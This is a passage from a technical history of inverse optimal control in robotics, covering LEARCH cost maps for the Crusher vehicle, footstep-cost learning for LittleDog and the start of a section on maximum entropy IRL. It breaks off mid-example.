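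LEARCH has no explicit penalty on complicated cost functions and instead limits their complexity by stopping early. Without this limit, it could meet every margin just by scaling up small differences in cost, as linear MMP could without its penalty. For example, if each fitted function stays between −1 and 1 and the step size is 0.1, 20 rounds can move a log-cost at most 2 from zero, so no cell can cost more than about 55 times as much as another. Loss on held-out paths can show when further rounds stop helping. A simpler regressor also slows the growth in complexity, so the engineer has to choose the regressor and the number of rounds together.

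The mixture gave the best results overall. It boosts linear functions until they make no more progress and then fits a single small tree. The tree's output becomes a new feature, as in MMPBoost, rather than being added directly to the log-cost, so later linear rounds can adjust its influence. A linear function with a few trees did well on both training and validation paths. Ratliff and colleagues remark that engineers' hand-made cost functions often had much the same form, mostly linear with a few special cases. LEARCH later replaced these hand-made functions on the Crusher robot.

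## 2006 to 2012: terrain cost maps for the Crusher robot

Crusher was a six-wheeled off-road vehicle that Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center built for UPI, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It could climb steep slopes and cross ditches, large boulders and dense vegetation. A map that only divided the ground into passable and impassable was of little use for Crusher, because it could drive over most things with varying difficulty. It needed a map of terrain costs to determine, for example, how far to push through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch.

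### Drawing paths on satellite images

Crusher drove courses of up to 20 km, with waypoints 200 to 1,000 metres apart, but its sensors reached 60 metres at most. Without a map made in advance, it could drive into a dead end and have to turn back. Software therefore converted satellite images, elevation data and aerial laser scans into a grid of features for the whole site, and a cost function converted the features into a prior cost map. As Crusher drove, it merged this map with costs from its own cameras and laser scanners. Field D*, a planning algorithm related to A* whose routes can cross grid cells at any angle, then planned the route to the goal.

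In the first version of this system, a trained classifier sorted the ground into types, and an engineer set a cost for each type. Labelling and tuning took a day or two per test. *Experimental Analysis of Overhead Data Processing To Support Long Range Navigation* (Silver, Sofman and colleagues, 2006) reports tests of this version over more than 50 km. In *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008) replaced the hand-set costs with LEARCH, the boosted form of MMP. An operator spent an hour or two drawing the routes that the robot should take on an aerial or satellite image, and LEARCH learned a cost function from these routes.

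The drawn paths do not depend on the features, so the same paths can train one cost map from images alone and another from images and laser data. An operator can express a different priority by drawing different paths. Ratliff and colleagues show three cost maps of one area, one learned from short paths, one from paths that stayed on roads and one from paths that stayed near trees.

LEARCH raises the cost only of ground that the planner would otherwise have chosen, and lowers the cost of the demonstrated path only until the planner prefers it, so the path can still contain high-cost stretches. Some earlier systems instead labelled the ground an expert drove over as good and the ground beside it as bad, even though the expert may have ignored the ground to one side because it led nowhere useful.

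### Counting visits as the planner does

LEARCH compares the visitation counts of the planned path and the demonstration. With plain A* on a grid, a path either visits a cell or doesn't. Field D* may clip a corner or cross a cell diagonally, so it travels anything up to $\sqrt2$ cell widths inside the cell and pays in proportion. Crusher's planner also allowed for the size of the vehicle by averaging the costs of all cells within a set radius. Travelling a distance $d$ through cell $x$ therefore costs

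$$d\sum_{y\in N(x)}W(x,y)\,c(y),$$

where $N(x)$ is the set of cells near $x$ and $W(x,y)$ is the weight of each in the average. A small rise in the cost of cell $y$ raises the plan's cost by $d\,W(x,y)$ times that rise, so the count for $y$ must grow by $d\,W(x,y)$. If the path runs half a cell width through a cell and the planner averages equally over nine cells, each of the nine gets $0.5/9\approx0.056$ of a visit. Counting only the cells under the centre line would train a cost function for a planner that the robot doesn't have.

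Some planners use the highest nearby cost instead of the average. The whole distance then counts towards the single most expensive cell. The training objective is also no longer convex, because it subtracts the planned path's cost, and the negative of a maximum is not convex.

### Demonstrations that no cost function can reproduce

A needlessly long demonstration distorts the costs despite the slack, as in the example of the driver who covered eleven cells instead of ten. Suppose an operator draws a route around some trees that crosses 110 cells of the same kind of grass, when 100 cells would have been enough to clear them. The gradient at the grass's feature vector is $110-100=10$, so every training round lowers the cost of grass. The two routes would have equal costs only if the cost of grass were zero, but the planner requires positive costs, so the cost of grass keeps falling.

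Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, call such demonstrations unachievable. Their harm extends well beyond the trees in question, because assigning grass a low cost also makes it impossible to reproduce another path that takes a long detour to avoid grass. Such demonstrations are also common. Ratliff and colleagues report that people often draw paths a few percent longer than necessary.

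The repair is to normalise the two sets of counts before comparing them. Write $U_*$ for the counts of the planned path, sorted by feature vector, and $U_e$ for those of the demonstration. The regressor is then fitted to

$$\frac{U_*}{\|U_*\|}-\frac{U_e}{\|U_e\|}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad U_*-U_e .$$

If $\|U\|$ is the total count, which is the path's length, the grass example gives $100/100-110/110=0$, so it no longer changes the cost of grass. If the demonstration follows 110 cells of road while the planner crosses 100 cells of grass, the difference is $-1$ for road and $+1$ for grass, so training still lowers the cost of road and raises the cost of grass.

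Ratliff and colleagues divide each count vector by its Euclidean length rather than its total. They prove that the normalised direction has a positive inner product with the original direction unless the two sets of counts are proportional. Silver and colleagues state the same theorem for totals, but their proof uses a relation that holds only for proportional counts, and the theorem fails in general. For example, if a demonstration crosses 12 cells of grass and 8 of bush, and the planned path crosses 8 and 5, the original direction is $(-4,-3)$. Dividing by totals gives a direction of about $(0.015,-0.015)$, whose inner product with the original is about $-0.015$. Dividing by Euclidean lengths gives a positive inner product of about 0.010. This error probably mattered little on Crusher, since the two versions gave similar results in practice.

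A test with artificial demonstrations helps to show that normalisation specifically corrects for human imperfection. Silver and colleagues used a planner to generate optimal paths under a known cost function. Normalised and ordinary training performed about equally well on these paths. With paths that people drew, normalised training did clearly better on held-out paths, and it also did better with the onboard data described below.

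### Corridors around the drawn path

Operators also make small position errors. If an operator draws a path slightly too close to some trees, the trees fall within the planner's averaging radius, and training assigns them a low cost. Normalisation does not help here, because the demonstrated and planned paths cover different ground.

Silver and colleagues therefore treat the drawn path as the middle of a corridor. In each training round, they run the planner inside the corridor under the current costs, and the cheapest path it finds there replaces the drawn one as the demonstration. For a corridor that extends a distance $\beta$ to either side, the permitted paths are

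$$N_e=\{P:\ \text{every cell of } P \text{ lies within } \beta \text{ of some cell of the drawn path}\},$$

and the objective for one map, leaving out any penalty on complexity, becomes

$$\min_{P\in N_e}\sum_{x\in P}c(f_x)\;-\;\min_{P}\sum_{x\in P}\big(c(f_x)-l_x\big).$$

In one example, two drawn paths passed slightly too close to trees. This kept the trees' cost too low for the planner to reproduce one of the paths. With corridors, the trees' average cost tripled and the planner went around them.

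The new objective is not convex, because its first term is now a minimum. Suppose a corridor contains a strip of gravel and a strip of grass. If the initial costs slightly favour the grass, the replanned demonstration runs along it, training lowers the cost of grass, and the next replanned demonstration follows the grass again. With different starting costs, training could have settled on gravel. Silver and colleagues accept that a single demonstration can lead to a poor solution in this way, but say that the problem disappeared in practice when they trained on several.

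On held-out overhead paths, small corridors reduced the loss compared with no corridor, but wide ones lost this benefit because they smoothed away details that the operator had intended. The onboard data showed the same pattern, though the effect was small, with the loss staying between 0.588 and 0.604 for corridor sizes of up to 180 cm. Held-out paths can at least be used to choose the corridor width. Silver and colleagues measured the loss against the original held-out paths, without replanning them, so using a corridor could not make the test easier.

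### Learned and engineered maps on paper

For the overhead comparisons, Silver and colleagues averaged a smoothed loss, like the one that Ratliff and colleagues tried in 2006, over the planned path $P$. With $P_e$ for the drawn path, it is

$$L(P,P_e)=\frac1{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\Big[1-\exp\Big(-\min_{y\in P_e}\|x-y\|^2/\sigma^2\Big)\Big].$$

The published versions omit the first minus sign inside the exponential, but the loss lies between 0 and 1 only if that sign is included. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the loss rises with distance from the drawn path.

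LEARCH trained a cost map from satellite images of a site of about 60 square kilometres, for which the team already had an engineered map. A team member who had not worked directly on the overhead costs drew the test paths. The average loss was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with the engineered one, a reduction of 18%. The 2010 article gives 23%, which is roughly the difference as a share of the learned map's loss. Both losses are far from zero, so even with the learned map the planner often chose routes some distance from those the person drew. These routes were not necessarily bad, because two routes through similar ground can be far apart.

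A timed trial on a site of 2 square kilometres gives a better idea of where the improvement came from:

| Cost map | Human time | Loss on held-out paths |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, with costs set by hand | 60 minutes | 0.56 |
| Classifier, with costs learned by LEARCH | more than for the full features, because of the labelling | 0.52 |
| Full features, with costs learned by LEARCH | 12 minutes | 0.43 |

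The engineered map took 40 minutes of work on the classifier and 20 on tuning the costs. When LEARCH learned costs for the classifier's five outputs, the loss was 0.04 lower than with the hand-tuned costs. Giving it the full features reduced the loss by another 0.09. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from not first reducing the data to a few named types of ground, rather than from choosing better costs for those types. The comparison covers only one small site, but it separates the two effects, which the larger comparison cannot.

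### Two courses in the field

LEARCH became the default way to make Crusher's prior maps in 2007 and 2008. The robot used the learned maps for more than 600 km of driving that the programme's sponsor monitored, and for hundreds of kilometres of other tests. That distance shows that the maps were good enough to rely on at many sites, but not that they were better than engineered ones.

To compare the maps directly, the team ran Crusher over the same course with each map. They did this at two sites, several months apart. They scored each run by adding up the costs that the onboard perception system assigned to the ground the robot drove over. On the second course, they also ran the robot without a prior map.

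| Course and prior map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, none | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove 2% farther on the first course and 3% farther on the second, but incurred 23% and 15% less cost, respectively. It also drove slightly faster, though having a prior map at all affected its speed more than the choice between the two maps did.

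The test was small, with only two courses and one run of each per map. Silver and colleagues treated every section between waypoints as a separate trial and found the improvement in average cost significant at the 5% level and the improvement in speed significant at the 10% level. But neighbouring sections of a run share the same weather and similar terrain, so they are not fully independent, and these levels probably overstate the evidence.

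Scoring by the robot's own perception system has drawbacks too. Engineers had tuned its cost function by hand to steer the robot well, so 23% less cost does not mean 23% less risk, and any hazard the sensors missed would not count. However, the scoring gives no obvious advantage to the learned map, because the cost function was not learned from the drawn paths and was more likely to share biases with the engineered map, which came from the same project. The results are reasonable evidence that the learned map was at least as good as the engineered one, though the savings in labour are clearer than the reduction in cost.

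### Learning from recorded driving

The onboard cost function had taken far more work than the overhead one. Version control records show 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters over three years, and Silver and colleagues estimate that the work took hundreds of hours. Learning this function from demonstrations is harder because the features are incomplete and change as the robot moves. A bush looks different from 15 metres away than from 5, and most of the route is out of sight.

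Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2011), in *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, dealt with this by replaying each drive and planning again at every moment:

1. Crusher's safety operator drives it by remote control through a set of waypoints, and the robot records its raw sensor data.
2. For each moment $t$, the perception software processes the recording up to that point and rebuilds the features that the robot had then.
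3. The planner plans from the robot's position at $t$ to the goal. Cells in view get their costs from the cost function being learned, less the loss. Other cells get costs from another source, such as the prior map or a constant.
4. The rest of the route that the operator drove serves as the demonstration for that moment.
5. LEARCH adds up the visits over all moments, counting only cells that were in view at the time, and updates the cost function.

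One cost function has to work at every moment, so the objective is a sum over $t$. Write $V_t$ for the cells in view and $f_x^t$ for the features of cell $x$ at time $t$. A path $P$ then costs

$$\sum_{x\in P\cap V_t}c(f_x^t)+\sum_{x\in P\setminus V_t}\bar c(x),$$

where $\bar c$ gives the costs of cells out of view. Those costs still affect which way the planner goes, although training cannot change them. The recording holds raw data rather than features, so when engineers alter the perception software they can run the old recordings through it again without asking anybody to drive.

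Step 4 contains an approximation. The demonstration should be the route the operator intended at time $t$, but the recording contains only the route the operator then drove. If the operator drives into a cul-de-sac, sees that it is closed and turns round, the route recorded for an earlier time turns back from a dead end that nobody had yet seen. A planner using a sensible cost function would not choose that route.

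Silver and colleagues filter out such moments. They first train an unusually flexible cost function on a single drive, then remove the moments with far larger slack than the rest before the main training. If even a flexible function cannot fit the driving at those moments, the fault probably lies in the demonstration. In a test on one drive, removing about 10% of the moments lowered the loss on the remaining moments from 0.532 to 0.493 and the loss on separate validation drives from 0.596 to 0.582. The filter seems useful but minor, since the validation loss fell by only about 2% and the result comes from filtering one drive.

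Replanning the demonstration also helps when the operator knows something about the ground beyond sensor range that isn't available to the robot. Even with a corridor of zero width, Silver and colleagues keep the driven route only where the ground is in view and let the planner choose the rest. The demonstration then agrees with the robot's own assumptions about the ground it can't see.

The training set contained less than an hour of driving over less than 3 km, by three operators in different places and weather. Silver and colleagues say this was enough because it provided hundreds of thousands of examples of cells to cross and millions of cells to avoid. Those examples overlap heavily, since each moment repeats most of the route from the moment before, so the variety of terrain in the recordings probably matters more than the number of examples.

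### Matching the costs to the planner on board

Crusher used a local planner to choose its manoeuvres rather than following its Field D* route directly. The planner evaluated a small set of short manoeuvres that the vehicle could perform, joined each to a Field D* route to the goal, chose the lowest-cost combination, and soon repeated the process. Because it never evaluated long sequences of manoeuvres, it often could not reproduce a whole stretch of the operator's driving in one plan, and this mismatch added noise to the learned costs.

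To reduce the noise, Silver and colleagues first learned a cost function with the global planner, Field D*, which can follow almost any path. They used this cost function to score the manoeuvres available to the local planner by average cost, with a penalty to favour progress towards the goal. The best-scoring manoeuvre replaced the operator's driving as the demonstration, and they learned the final costs from these replacements in a second round of training.

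They then compared four cost functions over more than 150 km, with 295 sections between waypoints for each. They could not use cost as the score because they were testing the cost function, so they measured the vehicle's motion and how often someone had to stop it for safety. An asterisk marks a difference from the engineered function that they report as significant.

| Cost function | Speed commanded (m/s) | Turning rate (degrees/s) | Changes of direction per metre | Safety stops per section |
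|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 3.24 | 6.56 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34* | 4.96* | 0.081* | 0.054* |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 5.93* | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner and replaced demonstrations | 3.39* | 5.08* | 0.082* | 0.030 |

Costs learned with the global planner doubled the rate of safety stops, from about 8 to about 16 per 295 sections. The global planner, Field D*, can turn aside at the last moment, so a moderate cost on an obstacle is enough to make it turn. The local planner must start a wide swerve early, which adds the cost of the ground it crosses, so it needs a higher cost on the obstacle. This is the clearest field evidence that a cost function is good only for a particular planner.

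With the local planner and replaced demonstrations, the robot turned and backed up less than with the engineered costs. Silver and colleagues suggest that the engineered function may have marked more safe terrain as hazardous. The evidence is weaker for their claim that the robot also drove faster with the learned function. The 2011 chapter compares the average speeds behind this claim, 3.24 and 3.39, and gives a p-value of 0.15, which is not significant by the usual standards.

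The claim of equal safety rests on very few events. The 2011 chapter reports 8 interventions with the engineered function and 10 with the learned one, while the rate in the 2010 article implies 9. With so few interventions, the learned function could have been considerably more dangerous without the test revealing it. The trials do support the claim that an hour of driving produced a cost function roughly as good as the engineered one, which had taken years. This is a strong result, because the engineered function was already good.

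### Asking for the right demonstrations

The operator still had to decide what to demonstrate. In the overhead tests, each additional path improved the cost function less than the one before, because its constraints overlapped with those of earlier paths. A single path past a kind of ground missing from the training set could add much more than a tenth path along a road if the first nine had already given roads a low cost.

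In *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) let the learning system request demonstrations. They developed one approach for situations that are new to the system and another for familiar situations where it remains uncertain. For example, a system trained in a desert has no basis for estimating the cost of crossing a marsh, and one trained on only a few bushes may still give uncertain estimates of how long a detour they justify. Silver and colleagues report that both kinds of request improved performance on new terrain and reduced the expert's work. The requests address a weakness of the earlier method, in which engineers discovered gaps in the training set only when the robot drove badly.

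Terrain costs also don't reflect how the vehicle moves, so two manoeuvres over the same ground get the same cost even if one is smooth and the other jerky. Later in 2012, *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, by Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, extended the approach to preferences between manoeuvres. They report that the learned preferences produced better driving than hand-tuned ones in head-to-head tests, both in simulation and on a real vehicle, and again took less of the expert's time.

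## 2006 to today: footstep and motion costs for legged robots

Crusher rolled over all the ground on its route, but a walking robot touches the ground only where it steps. With enough good footholds, a walking robot can cross terrain that would stop a wheeled vehicle, though one bad step can make it fall even on easy terrain. Its cost function therefore has to rate individual footholds, and the cost of each depends on the positions of the other feet as well as on the ground.

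Much of the early work on learning footstep and motion costs used LittleDog, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot about 30 cm long and weighing 2.5 kg. In DARPA's Learning Locomotion programme, six teams worked with the same robot and the same kinds of terrain. Kalakrishnan, Buchli and colleagues report in *Fast, Robust Quadruped Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* that the robot's legs had a usable length of about 13 cm, while the most difficult rocks in their tests were up to 10 cm high. A laser scanner measured each piece of terrain beforehand and motion capture cameras tracked the robot, so the teams could concentrate on planning and control.

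The robot has three motors in each leg and a body that can move and tilt in any direction, so its position alone takes 18 numbers to describe, too many to search directly. Teams divided the problem into three stages, which were planning a rough route for the body, choosing footholds along it, and computing the joint movements that carry the feet there. The first two stages need costs that weigh the shape of the ground against reach and stability.

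### Choosing one foothold at a time

In 2007, Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa, in *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, trained a program to choose LittleDog's next foothold as a human operator would. *Learning to Search* described a stronger version in 2009. Both work as follows:

1. Take the current positions of the four feet and note which foot moves next.
2. Lay out a square of 31 by 31 candidate positions for that foot, 961 in all.
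3. Compute the features and the cost of every candidate.
4. Step to the candidate with the lowest cost.

An operator drove the robot across the terrain by remote control, and each training example paired a stance with the foothold the operator chose next. Training uses LEARCH with single-step plans, so the program tries all 961 candidate footholds instead of running a planner. The regressors are small neural networks, with one hidden layer of 15 units in the 2009 version.

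The terrain features describe the ground under the candidate. The 2007 version used only the height of the ground and seven blurred copies of the height map. These features can reveal a crack, because the ground there is lower than the blurred average around it. The 2009 version also fitted a quadratic surface to the ground at two scales, which gives the local slope and curvature directly.

The action features describe what the robot must do to take the step. They include the distances from the candidate foothold to each of the other feet and to the moving foot's old position, which show how far the robot must stretch. Another feature is based on the support triangle, formed by the three feet that stay on the ground. If the robot moves slowly, it stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above this triangle. The radius $r$ of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle measures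 the room for error. The 2009 version used $e^{-r}$, which changes most when the triangle is small.

The two versions also used different losses. With $d$ for the distance between a candidate and the operator's choice, these were

$$L_{2007}=1-e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{2009}=\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is five cells, a candidate one cell away has a loss of 0.02 under either formula. A candidate 15 cells away in both directions has a loss of almost 1 under the first and 9 under the second. Ratliff and colleagues report that the 2007 footstep experiment, which did not exponentiate its costs, generalised only with a loss between 0 and 1. They could use the simpler squared distance when they exponentiated the costs, and they attribute this to the wider range of costs.

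Crusher's planner added up the costs of many cells, so a wider range of costs could change the route. Here the program compares individual candidate footholds, so exponentiating a given cost function never changes which one it picks. It affects only how training handles the margins.

Trying every candidate removes two restrictions that A* imposes on MMP, so costs can be negative and the loss can be any function of the whole choice rather than a sum over steps. But the program doesn't look ahead, so it may choose an attractive foothold that leaves the next foot with nowhere to go. Ratliff and colleagues found one step of lookahead sufficient for their terrain, but Kalakrishnan and colleagues later found that LittleDog could still get stuck at wide gaps with that much lookahead.

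The published results are mostly pictures. On stances held out of training, the predicted footholds are close to those the operator chose. In a longer sequence over rocks, where each prediction starts from the stance that the previous one produced, the program places feet in cracks, which the operator had also favoured because they hold a foot steady. On flat ground, where the terrain features are the same everywhere, the costs still favour steps within comfortable reach. The pictures suggest that the program learned sensible preferences, but Ratliff and colleagues don't report an average error, a comparison with another method, or how often the robot would fall if it used the predictions.

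The same method was also used to choose grasps for a three-fingered robot hand. Given a direction of approach, the program chose among 48 rotations of the hand, 13 finger spreads and 4 distances from the object, or 2,496 combinations. The loss compared two grasps by pairing their fingertips in whichever way gave the smallest total distance, so grasps that differed only by a symmetry of the hand had almost no loss. With 23 examples on models of animals, the program usually chose plausible grasps for the held-out example, but some were unstable. It also grasped a shark by the fins, because no feature indicated that fins bend. The examples included the same models at different sizes and from different directions, so a held-out example did not necessarily show a new object.

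### Advice on body paths and single footsteps

Operators can drive LittleDog over moderate terrain, but on very rough ground even an expert struggles to choose a whole sequence of good footholds. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* (Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, 2007) therefore uses two kinds of advice that are easier to give. The expert draws a path for the robot's body across the terrain without choosing footholds. The expert also looks for places where the robot stepped badly and marks where that one foot should have gone.

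To learn from both, Kolter and colleagues needed one set of weights that determined the costs of body positions and of footholds. They made the cost of a body position the average cost of the low-level states that belong to it. In costs rather than their rewards, a body position $h$ with $N(h)$ low-level states $s$ then has the cost

$$c(h)=\frac1{N(h)}\sum_{s\in h}w^\top f(s)=w^\top\bar f(h),$$

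where $\bar f(h)$ is the average of the feature vectors. The cost of a body path is therefore linear in the same weights $w$ as the cost of a foothold. On the robot, they approximated this average with the features of all footholds within 3 cm of each foot's normal position under the body.

Both kinds of advice then become constraints in one quadratic programme:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w,\,\xi\ge0,\,\eta\ge0}\quad&\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C_\ell\sum_j\xi_j+C_h\sum_i\eta_i\\
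\text{subject to}\quad&w^\top f(s_j)\;\le\;w^\top f(s)-1+\xi_j&&\text{for every other foothold } s \text{ within reach},\\
&w^\top \bar F_i\mu_i\;\le\;w^\top\bar F_i\mu-1+\eta_i&&\text{for every body path } \mu .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $s_j$ is the foothold the expert marked in situation $j$, $\mu_i$ is the body path the expert drew on terrain $i$, and the columns of $\bar F_i$ are the average feature vectors. The constants $C_\ell$ and $C_h$ set the weight of each kind of advice. There are too many body paths to list, so the program adds constraints as it finds violations, much like the cutting-plane algorithm for structural SVMs.

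The margin here is always 1, where MMP would use the loss, and it applies to every body path, including the expert's own. Setting $\mu=\mu_i$ in the last constraint gives $0\le-1+\eta_i$, so each slack must be at least 1. When every slack is 1, weights of zero satisfy all the path constraints and have the smallest possible length. A programme with path advice alone would therefore learn only zero weights.

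Kolter and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it matters less once footstep advice is included. A slack of 1 cancels the margin in the path constraints, which then require only that no other path have a lower cost than the expert's. The footstep constraints keep their margin of 1, which favours nonzero weights provided the expert's foothold has different features from the alternatives. For their tests with path advice alone, they used MMP's loss-scaled margin.

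The first experiment compared the two-level method with ordinary apprenticeship learning on simulated grids, each divided into 100 rooms. The two-level method found better routes when there were few demonstrated actions. The ordinary method overtook it when there were many, because it planned over every cell, while the two-level planner first fixed a sequence of rooms.

### What the advice contributed

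For LittleDog, the advice was one body path and 20 footsteps on a fairly easy training terrain, and it took about ten minutes to collect. The robot then crossed that terrain and a much harder one. The table gives its crossing times in seconds.

| Advice used in training | Training terrain | Harder test terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Body path and footsteps | 31.03 | 35.25 |
| Footsteps only | 33.46 | 45.70 |
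| Body path only | fell | fell |
| None | 40.25 | fell |

On the test terrain, the robot with both kinds of advice took 23% less time than with footstep advice alone, which led it along a roundabout route. With body path advice alone, the robot did worse than with no advice, falling even on the training terrain. A path constrains only averages over many footholds, so the weights can favour the right route and still rank individual footholds badly.

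The comparison is useful because the walking system stayed the same and only the advice behind the costs changed. But it is very small, with one time for each combination and no count of attempts. A single slip can cause a fall, so the table can't show how reliable any version was. Still, the versions that finished ranked in the same order on both terrains, and the planned footsteps differed greatly before and after training.

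Kolter and colleagues had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, but none of those attempts did significantly better than the one trained on ten minutes of advice. The ten minutes do not include the time spent designing the features or the two-level planner, which also kept the robot from choosing footholds out of reach or hitting obstacles with its legs. For comparison with the other teams, they cite a best time of 39 seconds in the programme's public evaluations, over terrain of similar length and difficulty, but caution that the results are difficult to compare directly.

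### Ranking footholds with terrain templates

Kolter and colleagues learned the feature weights but still had to design the terrain features themselves. *Learning locomotion over rough terrain using terrain templates* (2009), from Kalakrishnan's group, replaced these with features based on samples of real ground. A terrain template is a height map of the ground around a possible foothold, and each feature measures how closely a new foothold resembles one template. Small templates capture whether a foot would slip, while larger ones capture whether the leg has room to move and how close the foothold is to a drop.

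The group collected a large library of templates from many kinds of terrain and let the training choose among them. An expert picks a foothold $a$ in preference to another foothold $b$. If $r(y)=w^\top f(y)$ is the reward of a foothold $y$ with features $f(y)$, then $a$ should have the higher reward, so $w^\top(f(a)-f(b))$ should be positive. Deciding whether a number is positive is a job for a two-class classifier, so an ordinary one can learn the ranking. With logistic regression, the usual form of the problem is

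$$\min_w\sum_{(a,b)}\log\Big(1+e^{-w^\top(f(a)-f(b))}\Big)+\lambda\sum_k|w_k| .$$

The second term penalises the absolute size of each weight, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The templates with zero weights can be discarded, and the few that remain are quick to evaluate while the robot walks.

The ranking method penalises mistakes differently from the 2009 footstep predictor. The predictor requires a larger margin over footholds farther from the expert's choice and updates on the foothold that most violates this requirement. The ranking method doesn't account for distance in this way and sums over every comparison, so it penalises overrating a foothold 1 cm from the expert's choice as much as overrating a distant one by the same amount. Neither group compared the two approaches. In the 2009 experiments on LittleDog, templates gave better rankings than standard terrain features and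 generalised better to new terrain.

The complete system that Kalakrishnan and colleagues described in 2010 uses the learned ranking to plan both the body's path and the footsteps. Before a run, a program divides the terrain into 1 cm cells. For each cell, it adds up the rewards of the five best footholds near where each foot would be if the robot stood there. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds a body path through the cells with the best totals. While the robot walks, another program chooses the next four footholds one after another, combining the terrain rewards with features of the robot's pose.

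Adding up the costs of the best footholds suits this robot better than the averages that Kolter and colleagues used. Suppose one body position offers three footholds with costs of 1, 1 and 10, and another offers three with costs of 3. The averages are 4 and 3, so a planner using them would choose the second position, even though the first has footholds that cost only 1. Kolter and colleagues considered using the best foothold instead, but averages kept the body costs linear in the weights. They also suggested that averages worked well because a foot does not always land where the planner intended. Kalakrishnan and colleagues trained only on footholds, so they did not need linear path costs.

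### How much of the performance came from learning

Kalakrishnan and colleagues report speeds of 7.2 to 13 cm per second, about a quarter to almost half a body length per second. With its normal gait, the robot climbed steps of up to 10 cm. It crossed gaps of 15 cm when a planner related to A* chose the whole sequence of footholds in advance. Special lunging movements raised these limits to 12 cm for steps and 17 cm for gaps. An outside team also tested the software on terrain its developers had never seen, and in the final results the robot crossed every test terrain.

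That is strong evidence that the system as a whole generalised, although Kalakrishnan and colleagues do not say how many attempts each terrain took. A user also had to specify which types of terrain called for lunging or for planning in advance.

It is unknown how much the foothold ranking contributed to this success, because no reported run replaced it with hand-set rewards. Other parts of the system clearly contributed. Older planners kept the robot's centre of mass above the support triangle, so the robot often had to pause with all four feet on the ground while it shifted its body. Kalakrishnan and colleagues planned the body's acceleration as well as its position, which reduced this pause to 50 milliseconds per change of triangle and made the robot faster. A trajectory optimiser called CHOMP kept the moving leg clear of obstacles. Force sensors in the feet let the robot step over unmapped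 planks up to 4 cm high, which the foothold ranking could not have accounted for.

Two other complete LittleDog systems also combined learning with extensive engineering. Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion*, planned in layers. One layer searches for footholds under costs for terrain and posture, and lower layers optimise the body and leg movements that carry out the steps. A simple inverse optimal control method reduced the work of setting the costs, but Zucker and colleagues credit the robot's robustness to reflexes, feedback control and replanning the whole trajectory in real time. Kolter and Ng (2010), in *The Stanford LittleDog*, similarly name fast recovery and replanning alongside learning as the two themes of their approach.

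The best-supported benefit of learned costs, on LittleDog as on Crusher, is therefore that they save engineers' time. The crossing times reported by Kolter and colleagues are the only direct evidence here that different training data made the same robot faster or kept it upright. Any estimate of how much the learned costs contributed to the later systems' speed would be guesswork.

### Neural costs and policies trained in simulation

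Later work on legged robots moved from single footholds back to whole routes. Gan, Grizzle and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Based Legged Robots Terrain Traversability Modeling via Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to rate terrain for the Mini Cheetah, a small quadruped from MIT. Its inputs describe both the surroundings and the robot's own motion, measured by inertial sensors, so the costs reflect how well the robot is moving over the ground as well as what the ground looks like.

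Gan and colleagues used a neural version of maximum entropy IRL rather than MMP. Their demonstrations were not energy-efficient, so they ranked the demonstrations by the energy the robot had used and added a penalty for rating a less efficient demonstration above a more efficient one. MMP trains the robot to prefer a demonstration to the alternatives, even if the demonstration was poor. A ranking can teach the robot to prefer routes better than any it was shown, provided the engineer has a measure, such as energy, to rank the demonstrations by.

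Many controllers for legged robots now use no demonstrated footholds. Engineers write a reward for progress, usually with penalties for falling and wasted effort, then use reinforcement learning over a huge number of simulated steps to train a neural network to control the joints. Some of these controllers have two levels, as LittleDog's did, but here one network steers, another moves the legs, and they learn what commands to pass between them. Real robots have walked using such controllers.

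A simulator supplies much of the information that LittleDog's experts had to convey through their choices. If the robot slips off a rounded rock in simulation, the reward falls, and nobody has to mark a better foothold. Engineers still have to balance the terms of the reward, partly by trial and error. And a simulator that models only physics has no information about preferences that don't affect walking. A robot that can cross a flower bed without stumbling will need a demonstration, or some other instruction, to learn to go around it.

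## 2008: the maximum entropy alternative

The neural method that Gan and colleagues adapted for the Mini Cheetah goes back to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to predict the routes that taxi drivers would choose through Pittsburgh. They knew MMP well, since Bagnell had helped to develop both methods.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that MMP has significant drawbacks when no single reward function makes the demonstrations "both optimal and significantly better than any alternative behavior". It argues that this is likely to happen often, because people act imperfectly and a planner's model leaves out some of what matters to them. An earlier extended abstract with the same title, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, had already made the point about imperfect behavior. Slack lets MMP return an answer when no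 such reward function exists, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often people would take each route.

### Drivers who disagree

The three-route example shows the problem. Route D has 6 road cells, route A has 4 grass cells, and route B has 3 road and 2 grass cells. Suppose some drivers take D and others take A. For a demonstration of D, the losses are 4 for A and 2 for B, as before. For a demonstration of A, the losses are 6 for D and 3 for B.

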